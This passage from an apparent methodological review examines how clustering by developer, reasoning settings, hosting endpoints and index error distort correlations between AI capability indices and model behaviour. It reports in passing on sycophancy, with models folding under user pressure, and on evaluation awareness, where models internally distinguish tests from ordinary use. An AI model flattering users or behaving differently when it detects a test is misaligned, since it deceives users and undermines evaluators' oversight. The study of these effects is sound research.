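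For 28 models in seven groups of four, with both correlations at 0.5, the inflation is 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the panel carries about as much information as 28/1.75 = 16 independent models. That number would fall to seven if both correlations were 1. It would be the full 28 if either correlation were 0, because similarity within groups would then not affect the precision of the slope.

Merrill and colleagues' main panel has the same totals, but its groups range from one model (Meta) to ten (OpenAI). For unequal groups, m is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of models, which here is 164/28 = 5.9. The ECI values in their list give an ICC_x of about 0.35. With an ICC_e of 0.5, the panel's effective sample size would be about 15 models.

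An ICC_e of 0.5 is only an assumption for these forecasts, but it is not unreasonably high. The variances that Enevoldsen and colleagues report imply that model family accounts for about three quarters of the variation between models that size and reasoning don't explain. That share may be different for forecasts than for mathematics, and all the families they studied are open-weight.

The adjustment affects whether the main forecasting result is statistically significant. A correlation of −0.42 is significant with 28 independent models, but with 15 or 16 it would need to reach about −0.5. The usual bootstrap over models also ignores the grouping. Resampling whole developers would account for it, but seven developers are too few to give a very reliable interval.

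### More families or more trials

Asking models more questions does little to offset the similarity of related models. A simulation in *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) shows how much the number of model families matters. Piran proposes a test of whether models revise their advice sensibly when circumstances change, and ran the simulation to find out how many families it would take to show that the test predicts good decisions better than capability alone.

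Each simulated family had two models, which shared half of the variation in the underlying traits. The analysis fitted its predictions on all families but one and tested them on the family left out. It detected a moderate improvement in 51% of runs with eight families and in 74% with 12. With 12 families, it detected a smaller improvement in only 36% of runs.

Piran argues that more trials cannot substitute for more families. The simulation does not test this directly, since it used 192 scenarios throughout, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1 between families, 1 between models in the same family and 10 between trials of the same model. With G families of two models and T trials per model, the variance of the overall average is:

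(1 + 1/2 + 10/(2T)) / G

| Families | Trials per model | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 0.194 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.188 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.129 |

Ten times as many trials reduce the variance by 3%, while four more families reduce it by a third.

Deciding what counts as a new family can be hard. Piran groups models by documented ancestry, including direct fine-tuning and distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. Models from two companies could therefore belong to the same group. If the ancestry is unclear, Piran does not assume that the models are independent.

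### The forecasting results after adjustment

Merrill and colleagues added developer fixed effects to their analysis of the strategy game, using the four quantities that often fall. The correlation between the ECI and forecast quality went from −0.51 to −0.76, so differences between developers had evidently obscured part of the pattern rather than created it.

The stronger correlation does not necessarily mean a steeper decline, because removing developers' baselines also removes some of the scatter around the trend. Estimating the baselines reduces the degrees of freedom from 26 to 20, but a correlation of −0.76 would still have a p-value below 0.0001.

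More importantly, the adjusted correlation largely reflects OpenAI's models, because a fixed-effects slope gives more weight to developers whose models cover a wide range of the index. By the ECI values in the list, OpenAI's ten models account for 86% of the variation that remains after subtracting each developer's mean, or 63% if one ranks the models first. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone accounts for about half of the remaining variation when it is measured in ECI points. The three Mistral models account for almost none, because their scores are nearly identical.

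The other checks used all six quantities in the game, where the starting correlation is −0.42. Merrill and colleagues repeated these checks on the measles forecasts for 16 weeks ahead.

| Analysis | Models | ρ in the game | ρ for measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 28 | −0.42 (p = 0.025) | −0.40 (p = 0.036) |
| Weakest result after dropping one developer | 25 | −0.35 (p = 0.084, without Google) | −0.20 (p = 0.34, without Mistral) |
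| Strongest result after dropping one developer | 26 | −0.53 (p = 0.005, without DeepSeek) | −0.53 (p = 0.008, without DeepSeek) |
| Highest-ECI model from each release group | 16 | −0.68 (p = 0.004) | −0.53 (p = 0.034) |
| Lowest-ECI model from each release group | 16 | −0.55 (p = 0.026) | −0.32 (p = 0.23) |
| Highest-ECI model from each developer | 7 | −0.54 (p = 0.22) | −0.86 (p = 0.014) |

The result in the game does not depend on any single developer's models. Without OpenAI's ten models, ρ is still −0.37, though it is no longer significant (p = 0.13), mainly because only 18 models are left.

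The measles result is more fragile, as its correlation halves without Mistral. Merrill and colleagues attribute this and the other non-significant results to the loss of statistical power, but going from 28 models to 25 reduces power only slightly, and lower power cannot explain why the estimate itself shrank. They also give a better explanation, that Mistral's models forecast unusually well and contrasted with the large errors of some higher-scoring models. Since two of the three Mistral entries are the same model under different names, much of the measles correlation depends on very few models. It also depends on a comparison between Mistral and other companies, which fixed effects would remove.

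Keeping one model per release group addresses such duplicates. In the game, this made the correlation stronger whether the researchers kept the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring model. They also chose one model per group at random 10,000 times, and every draw gave a negative correlation, with medians of −0.61 in the game and −0.41 for measles.

The random draws show that the sign does not depend on which variant represents a group. They provide much less evidence about whether the result is due to chance, because all 10,000 draws come from the same 28 models. The 16 groups are also not fully independent, since several belong to OpenAI. Still, the game result remains significant when the sample is reduced to roughly the number of models that the Moulton calculation suggested.

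The last row of the table is weak evidence, although it looks like the strictest test. With only seven models, the −0.54 in the game is compatible with chance. The −0.86 for measles is significant, but it compares seven companies and could reflect any difference between them that correlates with capability.

### Adjustments in the preference and demand studies

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the positive correlation between tedium aversion and the AA Index was weakest when the Gemini models were excluded, but it persisted (r = 0.49), so a single model family is unlikely to explain it. But as the invented example shows, this check does not rule out that developers of high-scoring models share some other feature that makes their models avoid tedium.

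Developer fixed effects would be a more direct test, but this panel is poorly suited to them because five of its ten developers, including xAI and Mistral, have only one model each. The other five developers have 15 models in total, which leaves nine degrees of freedom. A correlation within developers would therefore have to reach about 0.60 to be significant, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary correlation across all 20 models.

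The researchers did divide the models by whether they reason before answering, which addresses a different confound. The trend was clear among the nine models that always reason, with a correlation of 0.83 (p = 0.01). It was uncertain among the nine that did not reason, with a correlation of 0.58 (p = 0.10) and a Spearman correlation of 0.28. Merrill and colleagues divided the models similarly for the game and found a correlation of −0.56 among 11 models that reasoned (p = 0.073) and −0.79 among six whose reasoning was off (p = 0.059). The direction stayed the same, but each group was too small to give a firm result.

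*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses developer-by-quarter effects, which give every developer a separate baseline in each quarter. These effects remove anything that affects all of a developer's models in the same quarter, such as a change in its reputation or a marketing campaign. An ordinary developer effect would remove only what stays constant over the whole period.

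This finer adjustment also discards more comparisons. If Merrill and colleagues grouped their models by developer and release quarter, OpenAI's ten models would form only two usable groups. One would contain GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from April 2025, and the other would contain the three versions of GPT-5 from August. The other four models would each be alone in their quarter and provide no comparisons.

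### What remains after adjustment

A developer with only one model in the sample contributes nothing to a fixed-effects estimate, because that model always equals its developer's mean and both of its deviations are zero. This applies to Meta in the forecasting study. A developer with several models also contributes nothing if they all have the same value of the explanatory variable. Romanou and colleagues left Tiny Aya out of their analysis of size because all four of its models have 3.35 billion parameters. An estimate for "seven developers" may therefore depend mostly on the two or three that have released many models of varying capability.

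Fixed effects also leave release date as a confound. OpenAI's models in the forecasting study run from a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 from November 2025. Comparing them holds the company constant, but almost everything else about training changed in those two years. A researcher can add release date to the regression, but if each new model is more capable than the last, they can hardly separate the effect of capability from that of time.

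A developer's influence on behaviour may also change over time. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while for Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3. Newer models are generally more capable at both companies, so changes in training are a more likely explanation for these opposite trends than capability alone. A single baseline for each company cannot represent such changes, and a single capability slope for both companies would average the fall at one with the rise at the other.

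Adjusting for the developer narrows the question, because the adjusted estimate measures how the outcome differs between weaker and stronger models from the same developer. If Anthropic's models are worse than Mistral's at certain forecasts because they are more capable, the difference between the two companies is evidence for the effect of capability, but fixed effects discard it. The adjusted estimate is closer to what Anthropic needs to know before it trains its next model, while someone choosing between existing models still needs the unadjusted comparison.

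## Errors and mismatches between the index and the model tested

None of these adjustments helps if the index score is wrong or belongs to a different configuration of the model from the one the researchers tested. Some errors only weaken a correlation, but others depend on the developer or on capability and can push the correlation in either direction.

### Reasoning settings

Many models can reason before they answer, and they often score higher when they reason for longer, so an index score applies to a model at a particular reasoning setting. The AA Index lists different settings separately, but the ECI does not always distinguish them. Epoch AI lists GLM-5.2 as "glm-5.2_max", which suggests that the model's ECI reflects the highest setting. In the list that Merrill and colleagues used, Grok 4 Fast has an ECI of 145 both with and without reasoning, while Grok 4.1 Fast has 151 with reasoning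 and 146 without.

For the measles, COVID-19, house price and hyperinflation forecasts, Merrill and colleagues set most reasoning models to their lowest available effort, and the Claude models did not reason. GPT-5's ECI of 150 may therefore reflect much more reasoning than the model used when it forecast measles.

This error tends to be larger for models with higher index scores. Many of the highest scorers lose capability at the lowest reasoning setting, while models without a reasoning mode, which are mostly older and weaker, lose nothing. Suppose two models have index scores of 130 and 150, but the second performs like a 140 when it cannot reason. If forecasts improve by one point per point of capability in use, researchers will measure an improvement of only half a point per index point. If the second model performs like a 125 instead, they will measure inverse scaling that comes entirely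 from the setting.

Merrill and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In the strategy game, models ran at their default settings, and the correlation was stronger among the 11 that reasoned (−0.56) than in the whole panel. They infer that low effort should, if anything, have weakened the measles result. The comparison doesn't support that inference, because the correlation was even stronger among the models with reasoning off. But the 11 models do show that the pattern can occur when models reason. Their correlation for the four quantities that often fall, with scores adjusted for scale, was −0.73 (p = 0.010).

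The other check was to rerun three high-scoring models with extended thinking on 300 measles series from eight seasons. The original CRPS values at 16 weeks were between 520 and 628 cases (lower is better).

| Model | Change in CRPS at 16 weeks | Change at 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | −22.4 | +5.2 |

Extended thinking made little difference at 16 and 20 weeks, although it lowered GPT-5.1's error by about 44 cases at 8 and 12 weeks. The new scores changed the correlation across the panel from −0.25 to −0.22 at 16 weeks and from −0.26 to −0.27 at 20 weeks.

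However, these prompts identified the data, and identifying the data had already weakened the correlation. The rerun therefore doesn't show whether reasoning would change the correlation of −0.40 that Merrill and colleagues found for unlabelled numbers. It also covered only measles, and only three of the 13 models that ran with reasoning off or at minimum effort. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to rerun all 13 on all 35 seasons to settle the question.

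In many other studies, readers cannot tell whether there is a mismatch. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off.

### Hosts

The same weights can also perform differently depending on which company hosts them. Epoch AI regards bugs and instabilities at hosts as the biggest source of evaluation errors. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison discussed results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the AIME 2025 mathematics test. The model scored 93.3% on six hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models.

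Artificial Analysis (2026) began to measure such differences systematically in August with its Endpoint Accuracy Index. An endpoint is the access point through which a host offers a particular model. The firm runs the official weights on its own hardware as a reference, gives the reference and every endpoint the same three tests, and calculates:

accuracy index = 100 × (T/T_ref + H/H_ref + L/L_ref) / 3

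T is the endpoint's score on 500 tool-calling tasks, H is its score on 250 hard academic questions, and L is its score on 25 questions about long documents. The subscript marks the reference's scores. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes the results as dated snapshots because hosts can change their software at any time.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covered 103 endpoints in November, and 24 of them scored significantly below their reference. If every endpoint had matched its reference, we would expect about three to score that low by chance.

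| Model | Endpoints | Below the reference | Range of the accuracy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 0 | 97.5–101.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 10 | 67.2–99.3 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 22 | 5 | 78.6–104.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 5 | 78.2–104.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 2 | 91.0–101.5 |
| Muse Spark Open | 5 | 2 | 93.4–99.9 |

The largest losses came from limits on answer length. GLM-5.3 got 63.6% of the hard questions right on the reference, but 24.8% on a host that stopped it at 32,000 tokens and 7.6% on one that stopped it at 16,384. On two hosts that didn't cut off GLM-5.3 Flash's answers, the model reasoned about 30% less and scored 7 points lower. Storing the weights at lower precision made little difference. All three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash with four-bit weights had scores in line with the reference.

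A host can also affect one outcome without affecting another. Two hosts of Muse Spark Open passed text values, such as booking IDs, to tools as numbers. The model's tool-calling score fell from 59.1% to about 50% on these hosts, while its scores on the other two tests stayed within 2 points of the reference. A study of tool use on these hosts would therefore underestimate the model, though a study of its factual answers might not.

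Hosts can bias correlations with an index because they are not spread evenly across developers. In Merrill and colleagues' list, only the Meta and DeepSeek models have a separate host, Together AI. A fault at Together AI would lower those two developers' results and look like a difference in how they train their models.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how readily 24 models help with requests that would shift power from one party to another, such as taking over a rival's position. For each model, they chose the hosting endpoint with the least compressed weights and kept it for the whole study, except that they had to move DeepSeek V4 Pro to another endpoint at the same precision. They turned reasoning off and confirmed this from the reasoning token counts each endpoint reported.

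They then built their own capability index instead of taking one from a publisher. It is the average of a model's accuracy on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, measured through the same endpoints with reasoning off. Scores ranged from 46.5 to 77.4. Kimi K2.6 scored highest, well ahead of the newer Kimi K3 at 67.8, so a published index that lets both models reason might well rank them in the opposite order.

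Martorell and colleagues used this index as an explanatory variable and found that models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent than when the same request came from a person, with a larger gap for more capable models. For requests that shift power, the odds ratio between the two refusal rates rose by a factor of 1.20 per standard deviation of capability (q = 0.010, a p-value adjusted for multiple tests). For other sensitive requests, the factor was 1.04, which was not significant. The two trends did not differ significantly (p = 0.094), so it is unclear whether the rise is specific to requests that shift power.

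A matched index of this kind covers only multiple-choice questions, and some models may have seen those questions in training because both tests are public. Martorell and colleagues therefore use it only to rank the models in their own panel.

### An outcome inside the index

A score can be for exactly the model tested and still be unsuitable if the index contains part of the outcome, which produces a part-whole correlation. The AA Index has this problem when the outcome is hallucination, because Artificial Analysis gives a 5% weight in version 5.0.1 to one minus the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

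Let H be one minus the hallucination rate and R the weighted average of everything else in the index. Then:

I = 0.05H + 0.95R

If H and R are unrelated, the correlation between H and the full index is still positive:

r = 0.05σ_H / √((0.05σ_H)² + (0.95σ_R)²)

Here σ_H and σ_R are the standard deviations of H and R across models. If they are equal, r is 0.05. If σ_H is three times σ_R, r is 0.16, because a component that varies more has more influence on the total than its weight alone would give it. A correlation of 0.16 is too small to create a strong correlation, but it can hide a weak one. With the same ratio, a true correlation of −0.15 between H and R would appear as about +0.01.

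The remedy is to take the shared component out:

R = (I − 0.05H) / 0.95

Suppose model A has an index of 50 and hallucinates 20% of the time, so H is 80. Model B has an index of 49 and hallucinates 80% of the time, so H is 20. Without the shared component, A scores 48.4 and B scores 50.5, so B now ranks as the more capable model.

This removes the direct overlap, but some indirect overlap remains. Another 10% of the index is accuracy on the same 3,000 questions, so if the study takes its hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience, luck with those questions still affects both the index and the hallucination rates. A stricter version removes the whole test and divides the remainder by 0.85. That also removes factual knowledge, which is a real part of capability, so it makes sense to report both versions. The ECI has no fixed weights to subtract, so a researcher would have to drop the overlapping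 benchmark and refit the index.

Refusals can create a less obvious overlap. PowerBench counts an answer that names no option as wrong, so a model that refused an exam question would score lower on capability and higher on refusal. Artificial Analysis notes that scores may fall if every available host of a proprietary model blocks a question, but considers the effect immaterial. Refusals are probably rare on ordinary exam questions, but a study of refusals should check this.

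*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also uses a capability measure that overlaps slightly with its outcome, demand. One of the measure's 40 items is the Arena rating, which is based on people's votes for the answers they prefer, and these votes are closely related to demand. The overlap cannot account for much of the result, because demand rose almost as steeply with a measure based only on knowledge tests (a coefficient of 2.48, compared with 2.75 for the full measure on the same sample).

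### Random error

Even without any mismatch, an index score is an estimate. Suppose that the observed score X is the true capability T plus a random error E that is unrelated to both capability and the outcome. The variances then add up:

var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that is real:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − (SD of the error / SD of the observed scores)²

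If the outcome changes by β per unit of true capability T, its covariance with the observed score X is β · var(T). A regression divides this by var(X), so the estimated slope is β times the reliability, var(T)/var(X). The correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Random error therefore pulls both the slope and the correlation towards zero, but it does not systematically reverse their sign.

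In the demand study, the capability measure has an average error of 0.11 and a spread of 0.81 across model versions, so its reliability is 1 − (0.11/0.81)² = 0.98. Within developers, after the study's other adjustments, the spread falls to 0.45 and the reliability to 0.94. The study reports 0.93, a difference that rounding in the published figures can explain, and concludes that error weakens its estimate by at most 7%.

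The index is less reliable for comparisons within developers because subtracting each developer's average removes much of the real variation but leaves most of the error. Here, the error's share of the variance grows from about 2% to 6%.

How much reliability a study loses depends on the developer. Before Epoch AI changed its method, the published intervals for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro implied a standard error of about 1.2 ECI points, if read as 90% intervals. The table applies this standard error to Merrill and colleagues' panel.

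| Models compared | Standard deviation of the ECI | Approximate reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 9.5 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI (10) | 11.2 | 0.99 |
| Anthropic (5) | 5.1 | 0.94 |
| xAI (4) | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| Mistral (3) | 0.6 | None (error exceeds spread) |

Error in the index does not weaken comparisons among OpenAI's models, because they cover such a wide range. Among the xAI models, it would shrink a slope by about a sixth, and the order of the Mistral models is essentially noise.

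By the same formula, PowerBench's small custom index has a reliability of roughly 0.92, since its intervals imply a standard error of about 2.4 points and its scores have a standard deviation of about 8.4. The index loses a modest amount of reliability but provides scores from the right endpoints and settings. The reliability estimate covers only the error that comes from which questions were on the tests.

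A second measure of capability can help correct for random error in the first, provided their errors are independent. This method, called instrumental variables, uses only the variation that the two measures share. The demand study used a score based on agentic tests as its second measure, and its coefficient rose from 2.86 to 3.07. This 7% increase is about what a reliability of 0.93 would predict. However, the agentic tests are also part of the main measure, so the two sets of errors are not fully independent, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

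### Selected, missing and reconstructed scores

Errors from missing or selectively published scores do not average out in this way. The ECI requires only four usable scores, so a single omission can matter. Suppose that five equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 146, 148, 150, 152 and 154. Their average is 150, but it rises to 151 if the developer does not publish the worst result and nobody else runs that test. The ranking would hardly change if all developers did this to the same extent, but if only some do, their models will look more capable than they are.

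Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards limit such cherry-picking, but developers can also optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores no matter who runs the test. Epoch AI concedes that the ECI overestimates some models as a result. Developer fixed effects would remove the inflation if it were the same for all of a company's models, but if the company optimises harder with each release, the index would record the added inflation as a gain in capability.

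Index values collected in different months may be on different scales if the index was revised in between. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that Artificial Analysis had re-based its index at least five times without changing the name. After a re-base, the same models typically scored between 0.56 and 0.88 times as much as before. An old model scored before a re-base can therefore look better than a newer model scored after it.

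The study therefore reconstructed a single scale from the underlying benchmark results. It treated a benchmark as a new item whenever its scoring changed noticeably, and linked the periods through models that had results in several periods. GPT-4o, for example, has results on 17 items from 2024 to 2026. Within each version of the AA Index, the reconstructed values had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.99 with the published ones.

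Reconstructed index values are harder to check when they are identical. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which tries to predict how well systems of AI agents perform, also uses reconstructed values, and the three models it held out to test its predictions all score 75. The index therefore gives no reason to expect the three to differ. The test can show whether the predictions are about right for models at 75, but not whether performance rises or falls with the index. Testing that would require held-out models whose scores differ by clearly more than the reconstruction error.

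## Replication within one developer's models

Another way to remove differences between developers is to study only one developer's models. If the more capable models forecast worse among OpenAI's models alone, a contrast between Mistral and Anthropic cannot have produced that correlation. Unlike developer fixed effects, this approach does not average trends across companies. However, testing each developer's models separately makes the panels very small.

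### OpenAI and Anthropic in the forecasting study

Merrill and colleagues reported separate correlations for two of their seven developers, using the four strategy-game quantities that often fall. Across OpenAI's ten models, whose ECI values range from 114 to 150, ρ between the ECI and forecast quality was −0.80 (95% interval −0.99 to −0.28). A permutation test with 200,000 random reassignments gave a p-value of 0.008.

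The trend within OpenAI's models is clear, but it adds little to the fixed-effects correlation of −0.76 because those models already dominate that estimate. The ten models also forecast the same games and answered the same questions as the rest of the panel, so a replication among them would not reveal whether the choice of questions explains why the May and November results differ.

For Anthropic's five models, ρ was −0.82 (p = 0.13), which readers can check by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both have an ECI of 143, followed by Sonnet 4.5 (147), Opus 4.5 (150) and Opus 4.6 (155). Because the first two tie, the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4 and 5, which deviate from the average rank of 3 by −1.5, −1.5, 0, 1 and 2.

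Now rank the models by forecast error, from 1 (smallest) to 5 (largest), and let e₁ to e₅ be the deviations of these ranks from 3. The correlation between the ECI and error is then:

(−1.5e₁ − 1.5e₂ + 0e₃ + 1e₄ + 2e₅) / √(9.5 × 10)

The numbers under the root are the sums of squared deviations for the two sets of ranks. A ρ of −0.82 with forecast quality is the same as +0.82 with error, which requires a numerator of 8. These rankings reach at least 8:

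| Error ranks of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.82 |

Each of the four rows represents two orderings, because the tied models can swap places, which makes eight orderings in total. Another eight are equally strong in the opposite direction, giving 16 of the 120 possible orderings, or 0.133.

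This p-value is higher than the minimum for five models, although Merrill and colleagues call it the "natural floor". The first row and its reverse cover four orderings, so the smallest attainable p-value is 4/120, or 0.033. Without the tie it would be 2/120, or 0.017, the figure in their paper's description of the statistics. Five Claude models could therefore have produced a significant result, but only with a perfect ordering, because even a correlation of 0.87 has a p-value of 0.10. A one-sided test would be defensible because the other developers' models had suggested a direction, but it would still give 0.067. The Anthropic result is weak evidence for inverse scaling.

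### What stays fixed within a lineage

Merrill and colleagues argue that post-training is "approximately fixed" within each lineage, so that only capability varies. If that were true, a correlation within OpenAI's models would come close to isolating capability. But OpenAI's training, including its post-training, changed greatly between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.1. The three OpenAI models with the lowest ECI have no reasoning mode, six others reasoned during the game, and GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning off. The five Claude models are more comparable in this respect because they all ran without extended thinking.

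Even so, the Claude result shows how hard it is to separate capability from other changes. Only the last row of the table gives a correlation of 0.82, so that row must describe what happened. If Sonnet 4 had the smallest error and Haiku 4.5 the third smallest, the errors rise exactly in order of release. If those two are swapped, the errors rise exactly in order of size, from Haiku, Anthropic's small model, through the two Sonnets to the two Opuses. The correlation with the ECI could therefore reflect either release order or model size.

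*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across the whole market, based on 757 models. The correlation is about 0.78 among the ten OpenAI models in the forecasting study, but it would be 0.97 without GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which are recent but less capable than the full GPT-5. Those two models therefore provide most of the little information the OpenAI lineage offers for separating capability from release date.

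Behaviour can also shift between generations without a steady direction. *The Moving Target* (2026) made 40 comparisons between adjacent generations of open-source chat models on trust benchmarks. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a simple simulation of chance variation, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse.

A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. This matters for lineages that researchers assemble from undated names. It is less of a concern for the forecasting study, because nine of its ten OpenAI models are dated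 versions.

### Generations and sizes

Researchers can compare successive generations of a developer's models or different sizes of one release. Both comparisons hold the developer constant, but they differ in which other factors they control for.

| Comparison | Example | What it holds constant | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive generations | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | The company | Release date, data, post-training, reasoning methods and size |
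| Sizes of one release | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | The company, release date and probably much of the training recipe | Size, and any training specific to one version |

The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Affonso's cooperation rates for OpenAI's smaller models show this:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Nano | No such model | 15.1% | 1.5% |

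Larger OpenAI models cooperate more than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models cooperate less than older ones of the same size. Larger and newer models both tend to score higher on capability indices, so the sign of the correlation between capability and cooperation among OpenAI's models would depend on whether the panel varied mostly in size or mostly in generation. Affonso suggests that larger models can better represent cooperative norms, and that changes in training have gradually made OpenAI's models less cooperative.

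Comparing sizes is usually the better way to isolate capability, but training can also differ between sizes. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026), models simulated people whose psychological states vary from day to day. The researchers ranked the relationships between these states by strength and compared the ranking with published findings. Agreement was 0.38 for GPT-4.1, 0.45 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.48 for GPT-4.1 nano, so the least capable model did best. The researchers attribute this to lighter alignment training of the smallest model. If they are right, post-training differed even within one release, but they inferred this from the results, and outsiders cannot check how OpenAI trained each version.

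Comparisons between model sizes are also easy to confuse with comparisons between model versions. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b the same 50 cases to approve or decline. The smaller model approved 34% and the larger one 12%, and they disagreed on 15 cases. The paper classifies this as a difference in size, because OpenAI released both models on the same day. Its other pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, disagreed on 26 cases but differed in both size and version.

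A single release rarely has enough model sizes for a significance test. Three models have six possible orderings, so even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 2/6, or 0.33. Combining several releases can give a lower p-value. If the outcome followed size perfectly and in the same direction in two releases of three models each, the p-value would be 2/36, or 0.056. With three such releases it would be 2/216, or 0.009. The forecasting study includes only one release of this kind, the GPT-5 group.

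### Trends that reappear within developers

The largest test of this kind, *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), studied how 60 models respond when a user pushes them for four turns. In one scene the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54, in another the user asks for a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, and in a third the user wants encouragement to quit their job and day-trade. A model "folds" if at any point it gives up the position it should keep.

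| Models in the panel | ρ between fold rate and the ECI |
|---|---|
| All 60 | −0.64 |
| All, after subtracting each developer's average | −0.58 |
| OpenAI (15) | −0.65 |
| Anthropic (10) | −0.60 |
| Google (10) | −0.39 |
| Meta (4) | No trend |

More capable models fold less at all three companies with large lineages, so differences between developers did not create the trend. A few models have no ECI, so some correlations use fewer models than the panel contains. The Anthropic and Google results are not significant on their own, since with ten models a correlation must be at least about 0.65 to be significant. But Parikh then wrote six new scenes and found a stronger relation within developers, −0.83, with a negative correlation for every developer with at least three models.

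This is much better evidence than five Claude models can give, but it still does not show that capability is the cause. Across the 54 models with both an ECI and a release date, these two variables have a correlation of 0.92. Parikh used partial correlations to separate them. If f is the fold rate, c is capability and d is release date, the correlation between fold rate and capability with date held fixed is:

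(r_fc − r_fd · r_cd) / √((1 − r_fd²)(1 − r_cd²))

With release date held fixed, the correlation between fold rate and capability was −0.23 (p = 0.097). With capability held fixed, the correlation between fold rate and release date was −0.10 (p = 0.464). These estimates offer at most mild support for capability, because they are sensitive to small changes in r_fd, the correlation between fold rate and release date. They imply that r_fd is about −0.62 among these models. If it were −0.67, the figure Parikh gives overall, the partial correlations would be −0.08 for capability and −0.27 for release date, making release date look like the more important variable.

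Parikh therefore describes the finding as a trend across generations. This contrasts with earlier research by Perez and colleagues, who found that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, grew with model size. Both findings could be true, because newer models differ from older ones in more than size.

In another set of scenarios, the effect of a wording change reversed sign within each lineage. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports how 45 models answered questions about choices with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Adding "right?" to the end of a question made early GPT models 4 percentage points more likely to agree, but made later ones up to 28 points less likely to agree. The effect went from +7 to −32 points for Claude and from +16 to −11 for Qwen. However, it depends heavily on wording, since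 adding "maybe?" instead increased agreement in all 45 models. Parikh notes that release date changes together with size, product tier and training recipe, so this trend is also observational.

Some studies have only one pair of models per developer. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often models' advice neglected the user's goal. The rate fell from 11.8% for GPT-4o to 0.9% for GPT-5.4. The paper describes such pairs as a "natural quasi-control" for scale and infrastructure, but OpenAI does not disclose the size of either model. Any two points also fit a line perfectly, so one pair cannot establish a trend. Google's models showed no improvement, but the older one already made almost no such errors, so this is not evidence against the OpenAI result.

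Other panels are too thin for the test. *AI Revealed Preferences*, for example, has at most four models from any developer.

Even when a correlation reappears within each developer's models, its slope may differ greatly between developers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared scores on GPQA and a software engineering benchmark. The correlation was 0.72 across all models and above 0.87 within individual developers' models. But each extra point on the software engineering benchmark went with 1.15 more points on GPQA for Google's models and only 0.23 for DeepSeek's. These slopes are uncertain because they come from four to ten models per developer, but a fivefold difference would make one company's slope unreliable for forecasting another company's next model.

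### A trend that failed to reappear

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied whether models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. The explanatory variable was model size rather than an index. Across 15 models from four families, the distinction became clearer with size, following a power law. The sample included only one or two sizes from most families.

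In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family. The scores below measure how well a model's internal activations separate the two kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
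| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

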